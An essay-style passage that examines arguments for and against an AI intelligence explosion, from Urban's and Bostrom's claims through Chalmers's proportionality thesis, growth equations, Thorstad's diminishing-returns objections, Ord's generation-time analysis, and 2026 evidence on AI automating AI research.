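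An advantage of 15 or 50 times would still matter if the machine thought as well as a good scientist. Loosemore says that AI scientists working 1,000 times faster could go from school physics to relativity in a day. A little over three days would be more accurate, since Einstein took nine years from leaving school in 1896 to publishing special relativity in 1905. Only the thinking would speed up, so the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. Bostrom suggests that the mind might cope by working in a virtual world or through very small devices. Yudkowsky guesses that making AI researchers' brains 1,000 times faster might speed up their progress only 50 times, because they would still have to wait for their computer experiments.

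### Three million copies

The case for a collective superintelligence depends on how many copies of a model people could run. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 30% of that speed in practice, for a total of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Suppose its model has 10¹¹ active parameters, the learned numbers it uses to produce each token. Each parameter requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 10¹³ operations a second, and the company could run about three million copies at once.

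If each copy writes 15 times as fast as a person talks, the three million copies together produce as many words as 45 million people talking nonstop. The company could also run fewer copies at higher speed, such as half as many at twice the speed, until the chips cannot fetch data from memory any faster.

Memory is the most important thing the calculation leaves out. The calculation assumes thirty copies per chip, but even one copy's 10¹¹ parameters take up 100 gigabytes at one byte each, and NVIDIA's H100, a chip of about the assumed speed, has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Operators get around this by spreading a single set of parameters over several chips and letting many copies share it. But each copy also needs its own memory for the text it is working on. If that took 10 gigabytes per copy, an H100 would have room for fewer than eight copies, and the total would fall from three million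 to under 800,000. Many models also have far more parameters than they use for any one token, and the chips have to store all of them.

The calculation also assumes that the chips rarely wait for one another and that the company doesn't need them for anything else, such as training the next model. A model with ten times as many active parameters would run in a tenth as many copies. Even if the result is ten times too high, there would still be 300,000 copies, more than the staff of almost any research organisation.

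How much such a workforce could achieve is less certain. Yudkowsky recalls a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who, led by four chess masters, chose their moves together in an online forum. Yudkowsky concludes that people combine their abilities badly because speech carries so little information between brains, and he expects machines with faster connections to do better. But the crowd may also have lost because most of its members had little to add. Copies of one model would have the same training and blind spots, so a thousand of them may repeat a mistake that a thousand different people would catch. They would do best on work that splits into separate parts with results that are easy to check.

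### The chimpanzee comparison

Urban, like Vinge with his speeded-up dog, doubts that faster thinking can make up for lower-quality thinking. He argues that a chimpanzee with a far faster brain still could not grasp that people had built the skyscraper in front of it. Urban draws animal intelligence as a staircase and places a slightly superintelligent machine two steps above us. He says its abilities would be as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a chimpanzee's, and we could not understand them even if the machine tried to explain.

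A superintelligence can differ from people in quality in practice, though there is a good objection in principle. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computer program by hand, so in principle people can solve any problem that a computer can, and a quality superintelligence would merely be a very fast one. But a person would need many lifetimes to work through a program that takes a computer one second, and would not necessarily understand the result. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) stresses that computers are equivalent only if we ignore time and memory. He uses this point against the hope of running human-like minds on silicon, but it also explains how a difference in quality can be real in practice.

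The objection does weaken Urban's comparison with ants. People can write things down, check a proof line by line and use instruments they could not have designed. No chimpanzee can do any of this. We might therefore be able to understand or use some of a superior mind's work, even if we could never have produced it.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Urban next argues that machines would pass us suddenly. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, he says, all humans occupy a tiny stretch, even though we think of Einstein as far cleverer than the "village idiot", a comparison he takes from Bostrom. An AI that had climbed slowly through the animal range would therefore cross the human range almost at once, and people would see it go from amusingly stupid to smarter than Einstein with hardly any warning.

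Yudkowsky gives a biological reason to think that human brains are all much alike. A complex mental ability needs many genes that work together. If it needed ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in 1,000 would have the full set, too few for natural selection to refine the ability. Complicated brain machinery must therefore be nearly universal. Einstein had the same kind of brain as everyone else, with small variations, and nobody has ever had a brain 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster.

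This is a strong argument against treating the best humans as the limit. It gives much less support to a sudden crossing of the human range, because engineers can need decades to get from the performance of one brain to that of another, even if the two brains are similar in design. Chess and Go show this. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from MIT, played in human chess tournaments at the level of a weak club player, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years later. Go programs could beat beginners by about 1970, but none beat one of the world's best players in a match until AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in 2016.

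AlphaGo Zero then went from beginner to far stronger than any person in three days, playing only against itself and without learning from human games. The three days don't include the more than forty years researchers needed to find a method that worked. Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could play millions of games and learn from every result. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a general AI couldn't pass human scientific reasoning in the same way. The obvious difficulty is that a computer can't check the answers to most scientific questions by itself, as it can check who won a game of Go.

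Recent general-purpose systems have improved much faster than the early chess programs did. The closest test of Urban's claim is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% at the launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had meanwhile replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, but the improvement over those fourteen months was still very large.

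ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to ordinary human ability, using unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reported a best AI score of about 0.5%. In July, its page *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30% for that model. In September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard supporting software and, on the same day, 37 percentage points higher (99.9%) with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

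The research group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A long horizon shows that a model can keep working without going wrong, but it doesn't necessarily show much insight, because a long task may not require it.

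This evidence suggests that AI crosses the range of human ability on particular tests in months or a few years, far faster than it did in chess but far slower than the hours Urban describes. The evidence does not give a single date for the crossing, because the abilities of present systems are so uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes AI as combining superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one field, so that a system may show great insight and then make an error few humans would. Such a system passes people one task at a time, and it may reach Einstein's level in some tasks before it reaches the village idiot's in others.

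### Whether intelligence is a single scale

This unevenness leads to a deeper objection, that no scale exists on which a machine could pass us. Chollet, who later created the ARC series of tests, argued in 2017 that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. He wrote that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses, and that a human brain put in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

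Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and nearly all of these have no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with programs that predict coin flips. One always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. A second uses Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of heads after M heads and N tails is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). It starts at 50%, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two thirds. After a few hundred flips it does almost as well on the 73% coin as the first program, and it can also adapt to a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time.

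Laplace's rule still misses many patterns. If a sequence of coin flips repeats heads, tails, tails, the rule estimates only that a third of the flips are heads, whereas a person notices the repetition and predicts every flip. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no real computer can run, would learn any sequence that a short program can generate. Each predictor does well in a wider range of worlds than the one before. Yudkowsky says human intelligence is more general than an octopus's in the same sense, and that this is why people have been able to walk on the Moon.

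Chollet also argued that a mind depends on its body, upbringing and culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little. Children who grow up without human company never acquire normal human abilities, and the most gifted person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience, but points out that this doesn't establish how much, or whether learning takes three decades or three days. His reply shows only that Chollet has not proved his case. It is a factual question how much experience a machine needs and how long it takes to get, and the answer differs from one field to another.

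Kelly makes the objection without relying on a theorem, by describing intelligence as a bundle of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and nobody has a measure that would rank the intelligence of a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus. He expects new kinds of mind that are different from ours but not superior to them. He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He notes that machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

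The trade-off argument is weaker for software than for physical machines. A large computer can hold a chess program, a translator and a theorem prover and use each as needed, whereas a crane cannot also be a racing car. Trade-offs limit what a designer can do with fixed resources, but a machine can have far more resources than a brain. Kelly also asks why human intelligence could not already be the maximum, since nothing else in nature is infinite. Yudkowsky agrees that physics limits intelligence, but the limit can be far above human ability, and AlphaGo Zero showed that the best human players were far below it in Go.

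Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, criticizes the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, using Urban's diagram as his example. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, he argues that AI became general when language models learned to attempt any task someone can describe. He compares this with the arrival of general-purpose computers in 1945, after which computing improved enormously but did not change in kind again. He concludes that any later threshold for AGI or superintelligence is arbitrary. He still expects AI to exceed people at more and more tasks, so he disagrees with Urban much more about the categories than about how far AI can surpass humans.

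Agüera y Arcas also thinks humanity is already collectively superintelligent, while individuals are "only smart-ish". Many bicycle owners, for example, cannot draw where the chain and pedals go. This view makes Einstein a misleading end point for Urban's scale, because Einstein worked with centuries of other people's physics. A machine cleverer than Einstein might still be less capable than the world's physicists together. Bostrom allows for this by separating the milestone of matching one person from the later one of matching all of humanity. He also gives individual brains more credit than Agüera y Arcas does, since even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills far beyond those of any other animal.

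In the most careful version of the objection, Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence exists, as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and that it comes in degrees. But nobody can turn it into one number without deciding how much each goal and environment counts, and equally reasonable weights may give the same system very different scores. IQ tests don't solve the problem, because language models can already score above the human average on them without necessarily having the wider abilities that may go with a high score in people.

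The lack of a single scale does not rule out superintelligence. If one system is better than another at every task, it is better overall, however we weight the tasks. Bostrom's definition requires a machine to be far ahead in practically every field, which comes close to this case. The objection is much stronger against claims about the stages in between, when a machine is ahead in some fields and behind in others, and against any graph that shows "intelligence" rising exponentially.

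### Why "170,000 times more intelligent" has no unit

Urban's most dramatic figure is an AI 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Such a ratio requires a quantity with a true zero and equal units, such as mass or money, which intelligence tests do not provide. An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people. The average is set at 100, and on most modern tests 15 points equal one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. Someone with an IQ of 130 scores higher than about 98% of people but is not 30% more intelligent than the average person.

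Urban also mentions an IQ of 12,952 and says we have no word for it. On the usual scale, this would be about 857 standard deviations above the average. The smartest person among eight billion would be only a little over six above it, with an IQ of about 195. Beyond that there is nobody to compare a machine with, so higher scores have no meaning as ranks.

Other quantities do allow such ratios, but the ratios differ. The model in the earlier example writes 15 times as fast as a person talks, and its owner can run up to three million copies of it. METR's time horizon grew more than 250-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, but that doesn't mean Mythos Preview is 250 times as intelligent. Kelly complained in 2017 that he could find no evidence of AI performance doubling at regular intervals. METR's time horizons now provide some evidence of regular doubling, but only in the length of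 tasks AI can complete.

In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil wrote that AI advances by levels, and that each further level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. The effort then grows exponentially while the level rises one step at a time. A single curve can therefore be misleading, because whether it shows an explosion depends on whether its vertical axis measures the effort, the level or what a machine can do at each level.

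Loosemore admits that no precise measure of general intelligence extends beyond the human range. He still uses the terms 100H and 1,000H, where 1H is the human level, to mean AI that makes discoveries and inventions 100 or 1,000 times as fast as people do now. This measure is rough, because discoveries differ so much in importance, but it refers to something people could observe outside the machine.

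## The mathematics of AI that improves AI

Urban tells the third and fourth steps as a story. In the half of his essay that Gizmodo republished, an AI improves its own intelligence, and each gain makes the next one easier, so its leaps "grow larger and happen more rapidly". These leaps take it from its breakthrough in physics to superintelligence in 90 minutes.

His figure of 170,000 times human intelligence has no unit, but taken at face value it is a little over 17 doublings, or one about every five minutes. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the first would take 45 minutes and the seventeenth about 0.04 seconds, in which the machine would have to design, build and test a successor.

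The claim that the leaps get larger is separate from the claim that they come faster, and Urban doesn't say how much larger or faster they have to be. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have tried to work this out.

### Chalmers's argument and its hidden premise

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

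1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He makes an exception for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest, which would stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine that people could in principle copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, so if they use one to make a human-level machine, they should soon be able to make a better one. Refining other methods doesn't always produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction also makes human-level minds, but parents can't have cleverer children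 by getting better at it, and a more exact copy of a brain is not more intelligent.

The third premise is Good's reasoning in the form of a mathematical induction, and it works only if the steps are large enough to add up to superintelligence. Chalmers therefore assumes a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument, and it does not follow from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

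The outcome depends on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next, and how quickly. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, the 49th is over 100 times as capable as the starting point. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation is still better than the one before, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If the gains shrink more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of the original 10%, capability has no upper limit, but a 100-fold gain takes about 10²⁰ generations.

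Chalmers thinks returns are more likely to grow than to shrink. He argues that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, but that this was enough for him to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both objections are sound, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little support, though they don't show that it is false.

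The thesis also depends on how we measure intelligence. If machines' ability doubles in each generation, four successive generations might score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a logarithmic scale. The gains are then 100%, 50% and 33%, so returns seem to be diminishing. Chalmers accepts this and offers a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises with the first. If the two are only weakly connected, programming ability could explode without much effect on scientific reasoning.

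### The growth equation

Many researchers replace the sequence of generations with a continuous equation:

dA/dt = k·A^p

A is the AI's ability, k is the pace of improvement when A is 1, and the exponent p sets how strongly current ability affects further progress. If p is 0, ability has no effect and A grows by the same amount each year. If p is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so A grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If p is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate of improvement.

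If A starts at 1, the solution is A = [1 − (p − 1)·k·t]^(1/(1 − p)) when p ≠ 1, and A = e^(kt) when p = 1. The table gives the results for three exponents. If k is 1 per year, the first column is the number of years.

| k·t | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | unbounded |

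The three curves start so close together that rough measurements might not distinguish them. By k·t = 5, A has grown 32-fold in the first case and 148-fold in the second. In the third, A passes every finite value before k·t reaches 5, so the curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

An exponent below 1 means diminishing returns, but progress continues. With p = 0.8, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, yet A still reaches 243 at k·t = 10 and about 161,000 at k·t = 50. These diminishing returns are much milder than those in Chalmers's sequence of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, where the total gain has a limit.

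### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent can be derived from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord gives its central equation as:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above 0 makes growth slower than exponential. If β is 0.5, for example, the percentage growth rate halves each time A quadruples.

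AI changes this because better technology also supplies more researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research, C is the amount of compute they run on, and A is now their efficiency, meaning how much research labour each unit of compute provides. Then L = C·A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the earlier growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. An efficiency gain speeds up research by adding labour (λ) and slows it down by using up easy ideas (β), so growth is faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give p = 1.2, while swapping the two values gives p = 0.8.

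Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who studied this question in 2025, use r for the ratio λ/β, whereas Ord uses r for the whole exponent. Over the long run, λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labour. If it is above 1, each doubling of AI labour leads to more than one further doubling, and growth accelerates.

Ord points out that this really models a labour explosion, because a more efficient AI provides more workers of the same quality. He treats it as a lower bound on what could happen, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

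The chip industry shows how both exponents can matter at once. A 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held only because companies put in about eighteen times as much research effort. Thorstad cites this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because he expects AI research to become less productive in the same way.

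But at one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings over those 43 years, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. In Jones's equation, that makes λ/β about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If research labour had doubled every time chips did, progress would have accelerated despite the growing difficulty. This shows that a feedback loop can accelerate even as ideas become much harder to find, though the exponents for AI research need their own measurements.

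### Solomonoff's doublings

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a loop in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems take over that research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in hyperbolic growth:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, speed becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling instead needs 14% more work than the last, as the chip figures suggest, the doublings take 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, and the total rises only to about 4.7 years. This assumes that AI researchers working twice as fast get twice as much done.

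Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because machines could become faster without thinking better, or the reverse. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, both intelligence and speed would pass every finite level within Solomonoff's four years.

Manufacturing is a more serious problem for the example than the growing difficulty of research. The twentieth doubling would take two minutes, and in that time the AI systems would have to design a new chip, manufacture it and start running on it. Faster thinking can shorten the design work, but it doesn't make a factory run thousands of times faster.

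### Why generation time has to shrink

Ord's analysis centres on generation time, which is how long one turn of the self-improvement loop takes, from one AI system to its improved successor. A continuous equation leaves this out, because in it every tiny improvement contributes to research immediately. In reality, an improvement helps only once it is in use, so ability rises in steps.

Ord compares this with the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. We hardly notice such short steps, but a step in AI research may last months or years.

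He proves that ability becomes infinite by a definite date only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many turns of the loop.
- The gains add up without limit.

If the first condition fails, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. Generation times that shrink towards zero don't always meet the condition, because their total must also be finite. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on have no finite total, whereas 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 1.64. The roboticist Hans Moravec found a similar threshold in his own version of Solomonoff's model.

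The second condition is much easier to meet. If the generation times shrink fast enough, A becomes infinite even if each turn adds only the same fixed amount. Larger leaps can't make A infinite if the generation time stays fixed, so only the second half of Urban's claim, that the leaps come faster, can produce an infinite result.

Growth can still be very fast when improvement comes in larger leaps. Suppose each turn adds A² to ability A. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If each turn takes three months, these five turns take fifteen months. The continuous equation with p = 2 reaches infinity after three months.

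With more modest leaps, a fixed generation time gives ordinary exponential growth. If each generation doubles A and takes a quarter of a year, A grows 16-fold every year. With the same quarter-year minimum, the doublings in Solomonoff's example take 2 years, 1 year, ½, ¼, ¼ and so on. After four years, computing speed has grown 32-fold instead of becoming infinite. A thousandfold gain takes about five and a quarter years, compared with just under four in the original example.

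Ruling out infinite progress therefore does little to rule out very rapid change. Ord says AI would create many of the same dangers if it only made research ten times as fast, because a decade of progress would then happen every year.

He thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Some loops take decades, such as replacing the extreme-ultraviolet process that prints the most advanced chips. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work, in seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of gains quickly if nothing else changes.

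Ord suggests that progress might start as exponential growth at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall. Once generation times can fall no further, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as ability nears some limit.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates discovery in general as a search in which intelligence affects which hypothesis is tested but not how long the test takes. In this model, a system that always chooses the best hypothesis is at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses. Even the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to make every available discovery when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were 100 times faster. These results follow largely from the assumption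 that intelligence can't shorten a test. The assumption is realistic for some experiments, but a clever researcher may also find a quicker test or a way to do without one.

Generation time also affects how we should read the data. Suppose an AI's ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising in the same way, A is roughly e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite, even though the early data look like the beginning of a curve with p above 1. More generally, Ord shows that no finite stretch of measurements can confirm or rule out a singularity unless we assume a particular equation. He suggests that requiring AI companies to report their generation times may be good policy.

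### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats AI self-improvement as a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it think more. He calls the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and asks whether they are large enough to keep the process going.

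He returns to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, this time using the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new neutrons, a figure also called k. This was just above the threshold of 1, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

That was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 without these late neutrons, the neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return per generation would have been the same, but the shorter generation time would have made the reaction 1,200 times as fast. Fermi could approach the threshold safely because he understood uranium and neutrons. Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands the ways of improving a mind nearly as well.

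He describes three possible outcomes in terms of k, which he uses loosely to mean the return on an AI's investment in itself. In one, an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. For example, an AI's returns might grow only with the logarithm of its effort. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work would give it 6.9 further units, and reinvesting those would raise the return by 0.1%. People might then build machines as clever as John von Neumann, but millions of them would achieve only slightly more than a single machine.

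A loop with k below 1 could still be valuable. If each improvement leads on average to k more, the total is 1/(1 − k) times the number that people make themselves. That is twice as many when k is 0.5 and ten times as many when k is 0.9, although people have to keep supplying new improvements for progress to continue.

In an "intelligence combustion", k is just above 1, as it has been for the world economy. No single AI matters much compared with billions of people, and AI raises the growth rate gradually as it takes over more work. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to Robin Hanson. Growth can still speed up until the economy doubles every year or even every month, but people have some time to react.

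Yudkowsky's third outcome is an "intelligence explosion", in which k is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly, without first building new chip factories. One of his arguments for it is that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains didn't become exponentially harder to produce. He admits that this is extremely simplified. It is also about how hard it is to improve brains by natural selection, which may be very different from how hard it is to improve AI by engineering.

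His better argument is that people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in many things, but have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Past economic growth therefore didn't include the loop in question, so it would be a mistake to assume that AI must follow the same curve. But for the same reason, we can't infer from history how large the returns from this loop would be.

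### Thorstad's case from diminishing returns

Thorstad thinks the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are much stronger than they look. If intelligence grew 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such a claim needs very strong evidence.

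Fast growth often stops, so past growth alone doesn't show that it will continue. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed long before then.

Thorstad expects AI progress to slow mainly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. In agriculture, rich countries increased research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He says AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems themselves, not the people working on them. Even a small decline in productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

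This is a good argument that β is above 0, but acceleration depends on whether β is larger than λ. The decline in productivity compounds from round to round, and so does the growth in AI labour. In the chip example, the work needed for each doubling rises by 14% while the speed of the AI researchers rises by 100%. Other fields may be very different, and drug research, where productivity fell forty-fold, could well be below the threshold. Thorstad's evidence suggests the threshold is harder to reach but doesn't show which side of it AI research is on.

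Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks will limit the speedup. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process is only ten times as fast. AI research depends on components and physical resources that won't all improve together, so the slowest will hold back the others. Yudkowsky would reply that an intelligent system looks for a way around a bottleneck, whereas uranium in a reactor doesn't try to push out the control rod. That reply helps only if a way around exists. But even Thorstad's example allows a tenfold speedup, which is the case that worries Ord.

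Another objection is that ability grows more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best chips grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

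This is a strong argument against treating hardware as a measure of intelligence. The evidence from chess and Go is weaker, because those results use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Ord points out that a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. On the usual scale, each 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. Neither Elo nor odds is the right scale for every purpose, and neither measures how much better a system has become at AI research. The efficiency model avoids part of the problem because it uses the amount of research labour instead of a scale of intelligence.

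In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Davidson and a co-author answer recent sceptics with evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. They conclude that the hypothesis still deserves serious attention. Someone could accept this modest claim and still agree with Thorstad that nobody has shown an explosion to be likely.

### What a ceiling would settle

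Thorstad's remaining objection is that physical limits end every fast process. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that some limit exists.

We can add one to the equation for exponential growth:

dA/dt = k·A·(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling, and growth slows to zero as A approaches it. If A starts at 1 and K is 2, ability can at most double. If K is a million, A can grow 100,000-fold before its percentage growth rate falls by a tenth. Both curves level off, but only the second looks like an explosion. A sceptic would have to show that the ceiling is low to rule out an explosion.

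Even if human intelligence is far below the highest possible, as Chalmers expects, AI could first reach one of several other limits that Ord lists. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best neural network well short of the best algorithm. AI systems may also lack the data to learn some skills, or the first system may have weaknesses that its successors can't overcome. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels, and none has to produce a perfect reasoner.

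The choice of measure also matters. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, which becomes infinite if a machine stops making mistakes, while its success rate only reaches 100%. An AI could have an infinite time between failures on some narrow set of tasks and still have a great deal to learn. Ord makes a similar point about efficiency, arguing that even unlimited compute might not make current kinds of AI good at work whose quality they can't check automatically.

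A ceiling on AI improvement also doesn't determine how quickly AI would approach it. Suppose that AI could improve 100,000-fold before any limit began to matter, and that k is 1 per year. That improvement would take 45 years with p = 0.8, 11.5 years with p = 1, and 4.5 years with p = 1.2.

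## What AI research now shows about the feedback loop

When Urban wrote his essay in 2015, AI contributed almost nothing to AI research, so nobody could measure the feedback loop he described. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and several groups have tried to estimate how much this speeds up progress. The evidence that AI speeds up research has become fairly strong during 2026. It is much less clear whether progress could keep accelerating without more people and chips, as it would have to in an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

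### The work that AI does

AI has taken over more of the programming than of any other part of the job. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*, reports that the company has since put the figure above 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, because an AI can write a long program for a minor purpose, and somebody still has to decide what is worth building.

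Agents are models that use a computer to work through many steps. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that they succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involve launching one and 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight hours.

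AI also helps decide what to try next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models released in 2025 had done better only half the time. These were decisions within projects that people had already chosen.

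Some systems improve training methods. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. This gain is real but small. On a common estimate, researchers make training about three times as efficient every year, which amounts to a 1% gain roughly every three days.

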